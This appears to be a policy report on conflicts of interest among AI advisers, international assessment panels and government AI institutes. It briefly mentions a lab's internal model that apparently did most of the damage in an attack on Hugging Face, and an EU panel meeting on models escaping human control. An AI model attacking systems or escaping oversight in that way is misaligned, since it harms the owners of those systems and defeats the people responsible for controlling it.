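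Governments can next compare the accounts of people who worked on different teams. A capability researcher knows how quickly the models are improving, while a safety researcher knows which tests they fail and a security engineer knows who could steal them. Such a comparison is already possible on the question of whether people at the labs check AI-written code carefully. Coxon said that they no longer do, and Kokotajlo quoted Dan Selsam, a capabilities researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

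Selsam was admitting to his own habit, which makes his statement more credible than a complaint about colleagues would be. But Coxon had worked at OpenAI too, so the two men may have been describing the same company. A similar account from Google DeepMind would add more evidence than another one from OpenAI.

Insiders can also share opinions without sharing an employer. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind complained in October that too much of the AI safety community was "a giant homogenous blob of correlated views", whose members read the same things and have the same friends. If he is right, safety researchers at three labs who all predict disaster may not have reached that view independently. But their friendships can't explain why three people, questioned separately, all describe the same failed test, with the same date and unpublished result.

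## Checking the industry ties of academic advisers

Officials who want advice from outside the labs often turn to universities. A lab can't dismiss a tenured professor for criticising it, so professors are freer to speak than company scientists. But many university computer scientists also depend on AI companies, and their job titles don't show it.

Some of these ties are financial. Companies award research grants, hire professors as consultants, and employ some part-time while they keep their university posts. Professors also start their own companies, and a founder's shares can be worth far more than a grant.

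Companies also supply things that universities struggle to provide. A researcher may need free computing time to run an experiment, or early access to a model that few outsiders have studied. A company can easily leave out a critic the next time it offers either. Professors want their students to find good jobs, many of which are at AI companies. A professor who used to work at one may still own its shares.

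### How common the ties are

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) looked up 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 whose research funding they could establish, 52% had received a grant or award from one of 14 large technology companies. Including past jobs and support during graduate study raised the share with some financial tie to 84%. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, 32 of 33 had such a tie.

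The wider figure of 84% counts an old internship the same as a large grant. It is also based on websites and CVs that left out a lot, and it would fall to 47% if none of the professors with missing information had a tie.

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with a company author grew from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Almost 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, so professors now have more reason to stay on good terms with companies for their students' sake.

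Newer counts differ because they measure different ties. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, checked the authors' employers on 58,687 papers about language technology. More than a third of the 2024 papers had a company author. Over the whole period, about nine in ten papers with a company author also had authors from outside industry. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, counted only papers that acknowledged company funding. The share of such papers at ten leading AI conferences peaked at 11% in 2020 and was 9% in 2022. Neither count includes shares or consulting fees, the ties most likely to matter to an adviser personally.

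### Why a blank declaration means little

The best recent evidence on disclosure comes from research on social media, which involves some of the same companies. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49%, at least one author had recently worked for, published with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Only 20% of the 295 papers disclosed any tie. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had one.

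Many of these authors were probably not hiding anything. Publishing with a Google employee was enough to count as a tie, even if the new paper was about another company. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), also led by Bak-Coleman, describes authors who disclosed company funding but declared no competing interests in the same paper. It suggests that researchers often consider their ties irrelevant. On their forms, governments should therefore ask "Has Google paid you?" rather than "Do you have a conflict of interest?"

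Officials also make the problem worse if they invite only famous professors. Among the 1,210 authors in the 2026 study, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no industry tie for 79%, but they almost always found one for those who wrote six or more of the papers. Officials may therefore have to look past the best-known names to find independent advisers.

### Whether ties bias advice

A company can influence research without changing anyone's mind, by funding people who already study the questions it prefers. In the social media papers, company ties were unusually common in research on why people share false news and rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. This fits the worry that companies steer attention towards users and away from their products. But ties were about as common as average in research on mental health, which could also embarrass the companies.

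AI research may have a similar problem. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites studies finding that papers with company authors increasingly focus on a few tasks and methods. Ahmed and Wahed expected something like this in *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), though they had no concrete evidence then of how industry's presence would affect the field.

Most of the evidence that funding changes conclusions comes from fields other than AI, including the drug trials that favoured their sponsors. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a study of nutrition research in which the odds of a favourable rather than unfavourable conclusion were about seven times as high when industry paid for all of the work. None of these counts of AI papers compared the conclusions of researchers with and without company ties, so anyone who says that a Google grant makes a professor's advice on AI law unreliable is reasoning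 by analogy with other fields.

The analogy fits some ties better than others. A professor who owns part of an AI company stands to gain from lenient rules much as a drug company gains from a good trial result, but one who had a small grant four years ago has little to gain. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, Google itself questioned a campaign group's criticism of the company because the group took money from Oracle, a rival.

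The two kinds of bias need different remedies. If an official suspects that ties have affected an adviser's conclusions, a second adviser without those ties can check the conclusions. A second opinion is less useful against bias in the choice of topics, because the independent adviser may have no research to draw on either. The official should ask the panel which questions it couldn't answer, and fund public research on them.

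### The leaders of California's working group

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, his office announced that three experts would help the state develop a better approach (California Governor's Office, 2024). They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former state supreme court justice. KQED reported that Li had opposed the bill. About two weeks before the veto, her AI start-up, World Labs, announced that it had raised $230 million from investors including Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned against the bill.

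The group published its advice in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report's opening pages give Li's affiliation as Stanford and do not mention World Labs. They also list Percy Liang, a senior adviser who co-founded Together AI, under Stanford, and Ion Stoica, a reviewer who co-founded Databricks and Anyscale, under Berkeley.

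The report addresses independence by stating that its leaders' work was scholarly and did not represent their institutions' positions, and that the scholars who helped them acted "in their own, independent capacity". Readers can tell from this that Li was not speaking for Stanford, but not whether a new law could affect the value of Li's shares.

Li, Liang and Stoica had already faced this criticism over a 2024 article that called for "science- and evidence-based" AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reported that five of the article's 17 authors, including these three, had undisclosed company affiliations. Another of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. The 2024 article later gained a note stating that several authors had "unlisted affiliations" and that the article reflected their personal views, without naming the companies.

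Casper and colleagues were right that policymakers might have read the article differently if they had known about the company ties. They also argue that industries have often used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. But 12 authors whom they did not accuse of hiding anything also signed the article, so company ties explain at most part of its argument.

California's report does not appear biased towards industry. It favoured more disclosure by companies, outside testing, protection for whistleblowers, and mandatory reporting of harmful incidents by developers. It also advised against exempting developers just because they have few staff, since small companies can build risky models. Such an exemption could have helped start-ups like World Labs.

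In September 2025, Li, Chayes and Cuéllar jointly welcomed SB 53, saying that it moved the state towards the "trust but verify" principles in their report (California Governor's Office (2025)). Their statement is weaker evidence of Li's independence, because the law's main duties apply only to large developers.

The group took some sensible precautions. Yoshua Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had both supported SB 1047, reviewed the draft, and more than 60 people and organisations commented on it. But the comment form had no question about funding, and Bommasani and colleagues summarised the comments without naming the commenters. Readers can't tell which changes AI companies asked for unless the companies published their own responses.

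In January 2026, seven months after the report, Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company calls the trust's members "financially disinterested". Later that year, Cuéllar became the company's global affairs chief, responsible for its relations with the US government, according to Reuters. The later appointment to the trust is not evidence that Cuéllar's advice was biased, but a form that covers only past and present ties would miss an adviser who hoped to work for a lab.

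### Philanthropic money

Philanthropic money could also affect an adviser's judgement. A researcher paid by a foundation concerned about AI catastrophe may find it awkward to conclude that the danger is small. Fathom's *Response to the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* states that philanthropists fund the organisation and that it takes no corporate donations, including from frontier labs. This is more than most commenters disclose, but an official should also ask who the philanthropists are, because a philanthropist may also invest in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, for example, is a major funder of research on AI risk and led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

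Supporters of regulation can have commercial interests too. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety helped sponsor SB 1047, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety problems. Critics said the bill could bring it customers. In July 2024 Hendrycks announced that he was giving up his shares, and he continued to support the bill. Giving up shares answers this kind of criticism better than promising to be impartial.

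### A declaration form

Governments can base their disclosure form on an existing one. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a completed checklist that covers funding, free access to computing or models, current and former jobs, investments, and relatives at companies with an interest in language models. Authors have to disclose these ties even if they don't think their work was affected. One author declared a job at a bank, and another declared a public grant that had covered about $70 of model use.

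Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that *Nature* asks about industry ties from the past three years, *PNAS* four and *Science* five. Chayes left Microsoft for Berkeley at the start of 2020, less than five years before joining California's group, so the Microsoft job would have fallen within a five-year disclosure period but not a three-year one. Li's post at Google Cloud ended in 2018, so it would have fallen outside both.

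$5,000 a year is a reasonable minimum for a financial tie to count. US rules for researchers with public health grants use that figure, but they count shares of any amount in a private company because such shares are hard to value.

| Ask the adviser about | Period | Declare | Usual response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares and options in AI companies, including a partner's | Now | Any in a private company; more than $5,000 in a listed one | Exclude from decisions that could affect their value |
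| Jobs, consulting and board seats | Five years | More than $5,000 a year, and any unpaid board seat | Exclude if current; publish if over |
| Grants and gifts, from companies or from philanthropies concerned with AI | Five years | More than $5,000 a year, including money paid to the adviser's laboratory | Publish; exclude if the laboratory could not continue without the funder |
| Free computing time and early access to models | Five years | Computing worth more than $5,000; any unreleased model | Publish, with any right the company had to approve the results |
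| Papers written with company staff | Five years | All | Publish |
| Close relatives and current students | Now | Relatives' jobs at AI companies; the number of students with company funding | Treat a partner's pay as the adviser's own; publish the rest |
| Future jobs | Now, and for a year after the work ends | Any talks with an AI company, and any job accepted | Exclude during talks; publish later jobs |

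An adviser's role matters as well as their industry ties. Someone who chairs a panel or drafts its recommendations has far more influence than someone who answers questions for an hour. An adviser excluded under the form can still appear as a witness, with the tie on the record, and leave before the panel decides. Under these rules, Li could have told California's group what a start-up can afford, but someone without shares in an AI company would have led the group.

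A government may need an adviser whom these rules exclude, because nobody else knows the subject well enough. It should then publish the tie and its reason for making an exception, and ask someone without a stake to review the advice.

An official should also ask for each adviser's full CV and check the form against it, because public records alone are not enough. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared journal editors' CVs with published funding statements and companies' lists of award winners, the public sources showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The official should then publish the form before the panel first meets, while there is still time to replace an adviser.

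## Choosing company scientists for international assessments

Most countries cannot test a frontier model or fill a panel with people who understand one. They rely on international bodies that summarise the science for many governments, and each body has to decide what role company scientists may play.

If an assessment body makes company scientists authors, it gets their knowledge from the first draft, but people with shares in a lab then help write findings that could move the share price. Company scientists have less influence as reviewers. They can correct errors about their own company's models, though they will probably look harder for errors that hurt their employer than for errors that help it. The body can also call them as witnesses, who hand over data, answer questions and leave before anyone discusses the conclusions, but it then learns only what it thinks to ask about. Excluding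 them protects the body's reputation but leaves its authors dependent on whatever companies publish.

### The International AI Safety Report

Thirty countries agreed at a summit in Britain in 2023 to support a shared report on the risks of advanced AI, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired it since. The contributor lists in *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) and its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) show how many company staff took part.

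| Role | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writers, apart from the Chair | 30, none listed at an AI developer | 33, none listed at an AI developer |
| Senior advisers | 32, none listed at an AI developer, though two had since left for companies, one of them Meta | 24, none listed at an AI developer |
| Advisers nominated by governments and international bodies | 33, three of them at companies | 31 as of July 2025, two of them at companies |
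| Reviewers from industry | 14 organisations | 18 organisations |

The nominated advisers are the exception because Bengio does not choose them. Japan nominated Sony's chief technology officer, according to the UK government's membership list for the *International AI Safety Report*. Companies mostly took part as reviewers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed both editions, while OpenAI appears only in the second.

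None of the company reviewers could insist on a change. The rules for the first edition, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gave the Chair the final decision on the scope, the writers and the wording. A government's nominee who still disagreed could have this noted in a footnote or appendix, but companies had no such right. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) page goes too far in saying that industry had no influence over the content. It adds that the writers used reviewers' comments where needed, so companies had some influence.

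The same rules called for openness about contributors' interests, which the report handled less well. Its lists give most people's employers but not their shares, consulting work or funders. Tamay Besiroglu, a writer of the 2025 edition, is listed under Epoch AI, a research group. In January 2025, Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics test. The 2025 edition uses FrontierMath scores to show how far OpenAI's newest model had advanced. The scores may be sound, but readers could not have learned of the tie from the contributor list.

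The 2026 edition lists about 70 informal reviewers without their employers. They include James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had joined Anthropic's trust the month before. The list of civil society reviewers includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology companies. Bengio's team could fix most of these problems by printing an employer beside every name and publishing the reviewers' comments with the writers' replies, as the climate panel does.

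### The UN panel

The UN allows company scientists to be full members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the panel with 40 seats. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people applied, the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

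The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists company posts for eight of the panel's 40 members. Four work for large American technology firms: Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. The others are at Sberbank, Multiverse Computing, CoastGIS and Ghamut. Nobody on the panel comes from OpenAI or Anthropic. Three other members founded or co-founded technology businesses, including Alibaba Cloud, bringing the number with a known company tie to 11. The number may be higher, because the biographies are only two or three sentences long and may omit shares or consulting.

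The resolution allows at most two members with the same nationality or affiliation, and it bars UN employees. A Google scientist can therefore sit on the panel, but a statistician at the World Health Organization cannot. This is odd given that, as Oweke recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments argued about how much influence they should have but widely agreed on keeping big technology companies at a distance.

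Candidates must disclose every financial, professional and personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. But the resolution does not require the UN to publish them. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complained that the panel's first report contained no declarations from individual members. The report listed its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their donations. Tucker and colleagues stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture. They asked for published declarations and a standing committee that could make a member withdraw from a subject. Dignum's service on the UN body that proposed the panel, which the article discloses, makes the criticism a little more persuasive.

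When the UN keeps members' disclosures secret, a journalist who learns that a member advises a lab can't tell whether the member hid the tie or the UN already knew and judged it harmless.

Some states objected too. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The US delegation said the panel exceeded the UN's mandate and complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, according to the Inquirer. The UN published its selection criteria, but the criteria alone don't explain why it chose these 40 people over more than 2,500 others. Ukraine abstained because of a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. The panel's only Russian member works for Sberbank, a state-controlled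 bank that develops its own AI models, so that member could owe loyalty to both a government and a company.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU excludes company scientists from its panel of 60 experts, which helps the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities enforce the AI Act. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires members to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. During their two-year term, they may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The UN panel's four members from American technology firms would all fail this test. So would an engineer at a small firm that sells scheduling software to hospitals, although that firm has little to gain from the rules on frontier models.

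The regulation does not ban members from holding shares, but they must declare any interest that could reasonably seem to compromise them, including the interests of close relatives. CADE's *EU seeks experts for new scientific panel to oversee AI Act implementation* lists financial stakes and intellectual property among the interests applicants had to declare. The Commission publishes the declarations, so anyone can check them.

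Most of the panel's members are academics, according to the European Commission, but some have experience inside AI companies. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI, and Hjalmar Wijk of METR spent days on OpenAI's premises investigating the attack on Hugging Face. The EU rule covers current ties, so people who have left a lab and outside evaluators can serve. Even when their knowledge of particular models is out of date, they still know which records a lab keeps and which questions its staff would rather avoid.

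A government should not count these three bodies as three independent opinions. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. Ten of the EU panel's 60 experts are named as contributors to the 2026 Safety Report, and five of the UN panel's 40 members contributed to at least one of its two editions.

### The climate and cancer panels

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) adopted a conflict of interest policy in 2011, after a review by the world's science academies criticised it for not having one. The policy distinguishes conflict of interest from bias, so authors who hold strong views on climate change have no conflict unless they or an organisation stand to gain. Authors disclose their interests on a confidential form, which a committee reviews. In exceptional cases, the IPCC can keep an author who has a conflict if the author's contribution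 is unique, the conflict can be managed, and the IPCC publishes its reasons.

The policy did not exclude oil company scientists. The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming had lead authors from ExxonMobil and Saudi Aramco, and campaigners objected. The ExxonMobil scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, worked on the chapter about how the world could limit warming to 1.5°C. The report found that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall to net zero by around 2050, a conclusion that oil companies had little reason to want. Kheshgi was one of about a dozen lead authors of the chapter, and they were summarising research that anyone could read, unlike an AI company's tests of an unreleased model.

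Campaign groups can cause the same trouble. In 2011 an IPCC report on renewable energy drew heavy criticism because one of its lead authors worked for Greenpeace, and the IPCC's press release led with a scenario he had helped write.

At the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, only working group members who have no conflicts of interest can help decide whether a substance causes cancer. Experts who have a conflict but know something the group needs can attend as "invited specialists". They answer questions and may draft some background text, but they can't write about the cancer data or join the final evaluation. Companies and campaign groups can send observers, who can't draft any text. IARC publishes the participants' relevant interests.

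One invited specialist at the International Agency for Research on Cancer's 2015 meeting on the weedkiller glyphosate worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. Monsanto, which made the weedkiller, sent an observer. The working group decided that glyphosate probably causes cancer, and Monsanto attacked the decision fiercely, even though its observer had attended the meeting.

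IARC's rule that it considers only publicly available studies mattered more than its rule about people. Aaron Blair, who chaired the meeting, knew of unpublished data from a large study of American farmers that showed no link between glyphosate and cancer. The group could not use the data, which he later testified would have changed its analysis. The European Food Safety Authority, which did see unpublished company studies, concluded later that year that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people. The two bodies were also asking somewhat different questions.

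### One candidate under five sets of rules

Suppose the head of capability evaluation at a frontier lab holds $20 million of the lab's shares and offers to help with an assessment of dangerous capabilities. The table shows how the climate and cancer bodies' rules would apply to this person if they covered AI.

| Body | Could the candidate help decide the conclusions? | Is there another way to contribute? | Who would learn about the shares? |
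| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International AI Safety Report | The published rules don't forbid it, but Bengio has picked no writer listed at an AI developer | Reviewing the draft for the company | Possibly only the organisers |
| UN panel | Yes, as a full member | Informal consultation | The UN, but not necessarily the public |
| EU panel | No | A hearing, whose participants and conclusions the Commission publishes | The public, but only if the candidate became a member |
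| IPCC | Perhaps, if its committee thought the conflict manageable | Reviewing drafts, which any expert can sign up to do | The committee |
| IARC | No | Attending as an invited specialist or as the company's observer | The public |

If the candidate resigned from the lab but kept the shares, IARC would still bar the candidate from the decision, because it treats the shares alone as a conflict. The EU's ban on employees would no longer apply, and the Commission would have to decide whether someone with $20 million at stake was impartial. A ban on employees is easier to enforce, but it is stricter on a junior engineer with no shares than on a retired founder with a large holding. The EU could cover such founders by adding a limit on shareholdings to its rule.

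IARC's arrangement suits this candidate best. The panel could ask how the lab ran its tests and what the scores did not measure, then discuss the answers without the candidate present.

### Would a seat bring in the missing evidence?

The usual argument for including company scientists is that an assessment without them will contain no information about unreleased models. The 2025 Safety Report is a good test of this argument. The report was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced results from an unreleased model called o3, which did far better than earlier models on several of the hardest tests. Bengio had to add a note at the front saying that o3 had passed a milestone on one test, which he and many other experts had until recently thought was out of reach.

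If an OpenAI scientist had been one of the writers, that person would probably have known about o3 on 5 December but could not have told the others without breaching confidentiality. The report would have been just as out of date.

The UN panel, which has members from Google DeepMind and Meta, has had a similar experience. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Tucker and colleagues add that the panel's own claims about what AI can do rest heavily on evidence from developers. Including scientists from two companies did not end this dependence on developers, and those scientists could not have shown the panel what OpenAI or Anthropic had found.

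A legal duty to supply data addresses the problem more directly. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describes how the EU panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. The rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, needs the backing of at least a third of the panel's 60 members and must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request covers only what the task requires. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. A provider that ignores the Commission's demand, or answers it falsely, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

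This procedure has weaknesses. Only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally two, may see what the company hands over. At least 31 panel members must vote for a formal alert about the model, and most of them would have to rely on what three colleagues told them. The AI Act also applies mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a lab keeps for its own use, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. And a rapporteur who has never worked at a lab may not know which documents exist.

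Company scientists can help with that last difficulty without joining the panel. Any three members can ask the chair to arrange a hearing. A rapporteur could use one to ask a lab's evaluators which tests they run, how they record failures and who keeps the records, before writing the demand for documents. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping human control and how well people can monitor them, and both subjects depend on records that only the labs have.

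The Safety Report and the UN panel have no power to demand anything. Governments with that power could pass on results, and the UK's AI Security Institute is well placed to do so because it tests models before release and its staff help run the Safety Report's secretariat. Companies would have to agree to that use of their data, or a law would have to allow it.

Even without new powers, an assessment's writers could ask every lab, a week before the text is final, whether it has a result from any model that would make a statement in the draft false. A named executive could sign a yes-or-no answer without revealing a trade secret. OpenAI would probably have had to say yes in December 2024, and the writers could then have marked the affected passages as out of date or waited two weeks. A lab that wrongly said no would risk exposure as soon as it announced the model.

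## Hiring government experts from AI companies

A government that learns too little from hearings and panels can hire company scientists. A researcher who moves from a frontier lab to a government institute brings years of experience, but may still share the lab's view of which risks matter and may want to work there again.

People who study the revolving door disagree about how the hope of an industry job affects officials. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) sets out the two main accounts. In the "human capital" account, officials enforce the rules more rigorously to show future employers how skilled they are. In the "rent seeking" account, they are lenient with firms that might hire them.

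There is a similar disagreement about people from industry. They know how a company works and what it might leave out of a report, but they may favour it without meaning to. Wei and colleagues call this cultural capture. Officials are more likely to accept the views of people they know socially, look up to or see as part of their own group, even if nobody has offered them a job.

### Evidence from other regulators

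deHaan and colleagues tested the two accounts on trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), who take companies to court for misstating their accounts. Treasury & Risk (2012) summarised an early draft, which covered 336 lawyers and cases from 1990 to 2007. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had tended to be more aggressive while they worked there. They were more likely to refer cases to the Justice Department or to name a chief executive as a defendant.

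This supports the human capital account, although ambitious lawyers may simply be both tougher and easier to employ. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that the study looked only at lawyers involved in litigation. He had found former SEC staff contacting current staff long before cases reached litigation. The study would not have captured any favour an official did for a future employer by dropping an investigation early.

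US patent examiners, by contrast, granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found this in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, using records of more than 10,000 examiners and over a million applications. About 1,000 of the examiners left to join law firms, according to the patent firm Boult.

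Two findings fit the rent seeking account better than the innocent explanation that examiners joined firms whose applications were good. Later patents cited the patents in question less often, which suggests that those patents were of lower quality. The leniency was also strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners.

In 2014 the economists David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used public CVs to trace the careers of US banking regulators. They found that more people moved in both directions between regulators and the private sector when enforcement was intense. If banks had been hiring officials as a reward for leniency, departures should have risen when enforcement was weak. The economists thought it more likely that strict enforcement makes people who understand the rules more valuable. That would give officials a reason to prefer complicated rules, which can also be bad for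 the public. However, the study compared overall flows of staff, so it could not detect a favour from one official to one bank.

Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad reported in 2016 that, of 55 doctors who had reviewed cancer drugs for the Food and Drug Administration between 2001 and 2010, 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies. This shows that such moves were common, but not whether those 15 had been more lenient than their colleagues.

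### Which results apply to AI testing

The results probably differ because of how visible the work is and what the new employer wants. An SEC trial lawyer works in open court against an opponent, so law firms can see who is good at it. A patent examiner usually decides alone, with nobody arguing against the applicant, so a favour is easy to do and hard to notice.

Regulatory capture also doesn't require an explicit agreement. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (DeChiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains that officials and firms can learn from past behaviour what each stands to gain, so investigators may find no incriminating email.

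A government AI tester who publishes a successful attack on the strongest model is likely to impress every lab, because labs employ red teams to do the same thing. But a tester who skips one more experiment before a release, or leaves a finding out of a private report, is more like a patent examiner who goes easy on a company that might hire them. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so the tester can easily guess who a future employer might be.

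Governments can make the work more like that of the SEC lawyers by publishing results under the testers' names. When they have to keep a result secret, they can have two people approve each report and record which planned tests were not run.

Senior officials need separate attention because a director can decide which labs to test and what to publish, and a study of individual testers would miss those decisions. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) argues that research on the SEC's enforcement staff has been inconclusive and has overlooked the risk from the agency's leaders. von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry in their final year in office.

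### Staffing at the British institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has recruited several of its senior scientists from frontier labs. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI and is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Her GovAI profile lists *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 proposal for safety standards and reporting duties, among her publications. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, previously led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. AISI says its more than 100 technical staff come from companies, universities and non-profits.

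The UK AI Security Institute's directors have had different backgrounds. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, was promoted within government in 2025. His interim replacement, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser who had also founded a start-up, succeeded him. Nate Burnikell, a career official, became chief strategy officer (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026).

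This division makes sense if Cox and Thomas are right about the risk at the top, since people trained at the labs can run the tests while someone who never worked at one has the final say. Leung's second job, advising the prime minister on policy, blurs the division. AISI's website lists its leaders' former employers but not their shareholdings, so the public cannot tell whether any of them still owns shares in a lab.

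The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays well by civil service standards. Its job advert *Cyber Security researcher* offered £65,000 to £145,000, depending on level. At the top level, a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230 more than doubled the base salary of £68,770. In another advert, AISI said it would consider paying a research director more than £145,000.

The labs can still pay far more than AISI. The average Anthropic employee's shares were worth about $44 million at the listing, more than 200 years' pay at AISI's top advertised rate. Recruits therefore need reasons other than money. The first reason Irving gives in *Why I joined AISI* is that coordination is important and under-resourced. AISI can also offer access to unreleased models from several labs, which no single lab can, and freedom from "product pressure".

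The low pay affects who applies. A scientist who has already sold $20 million of shares can afford to take a government salary, as can a young researcher with no children or mortgage. Others may accept the pay cut because they are very worried about AI. An institute that hired only from these groups could have staff who see the risks similarly, even if none owned shares.

By November 2026, AISI was describing Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as its former research director. Its careers page does not give their next jobs. If AISI published the next employer of every departing scientist for two years, outsiders could see how many went to labs it tests.

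### Changes at the American centre

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It hired Paul Christiano, who had run a safety team at OpenAI, as head of AI safety. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House. She left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and has since renamed it again.

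In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that while Burns was still being hired, the department replaced him with Chris Fall, a former senior science official at the Energy Department. An official would say only that the department had "decided to move in a different direction". At the time, the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models.

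Nobody outside the department can tell from this whether it was worried about a conflict of interest or punishing Anthropic. If the department had first published its rules on shares and former employers, the public could have seen whether Burns met them.

Fall resigned after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the department said his appointment had always been temporary. The department made Arvind Raman, director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's acting head. Raman had been dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026). The centre still had no permanent head in early November.

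The US center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That would pay for about 50 scientists at AISI's top salary and leave nothing for computing.

Burns's treatment may put off other scientists more than the pay does. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in a funding round before its listing (Fortune, 2026). Few people would give up a stake in such a company for a job that might disappear within a week.

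### Officials who join the labs

Former politicians are useful to AI companies for their knowledge of government and their contacts. Rishi Sunak, whose government created AISI, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then vetted such jobs, said there was a reasonable concern that Anthropic might gain unfair access and influence. It told Sunak not to lobby the UK government for the company until two years after leaving office.

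Sunak had left office in July 2024, so the lobbying ban covered only about the first nine months of the new job. The committee could not have stopped the appointment, because its advice had no legal force. The government closed the committee that month and divided its work between the Civil Service Commission and the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards.

George Osborne, a former chancellor, joined OpenAI more than nine years after leaving the Treasury, long after his restrictions had ended. His knowledge of government business was out of date by then, but many of his contacts were probably still current.

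Working for a government body and an AI company at the same time is harder to defend. Matt Clifford, the architect of Britain's AI strategy, took a role at Anthropic while chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder. He resigned from the agency in September 2026, after Chi Onwurah, who chairs a House of Commons science committee, raised a possible conflict of interest. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) quotes her saying "questions remain". His resignation removes the possible conflict from the agency's future decisions, but to judge its earlier ones, Parliament would need to know when Clifford and Anthropic first discussed a job.

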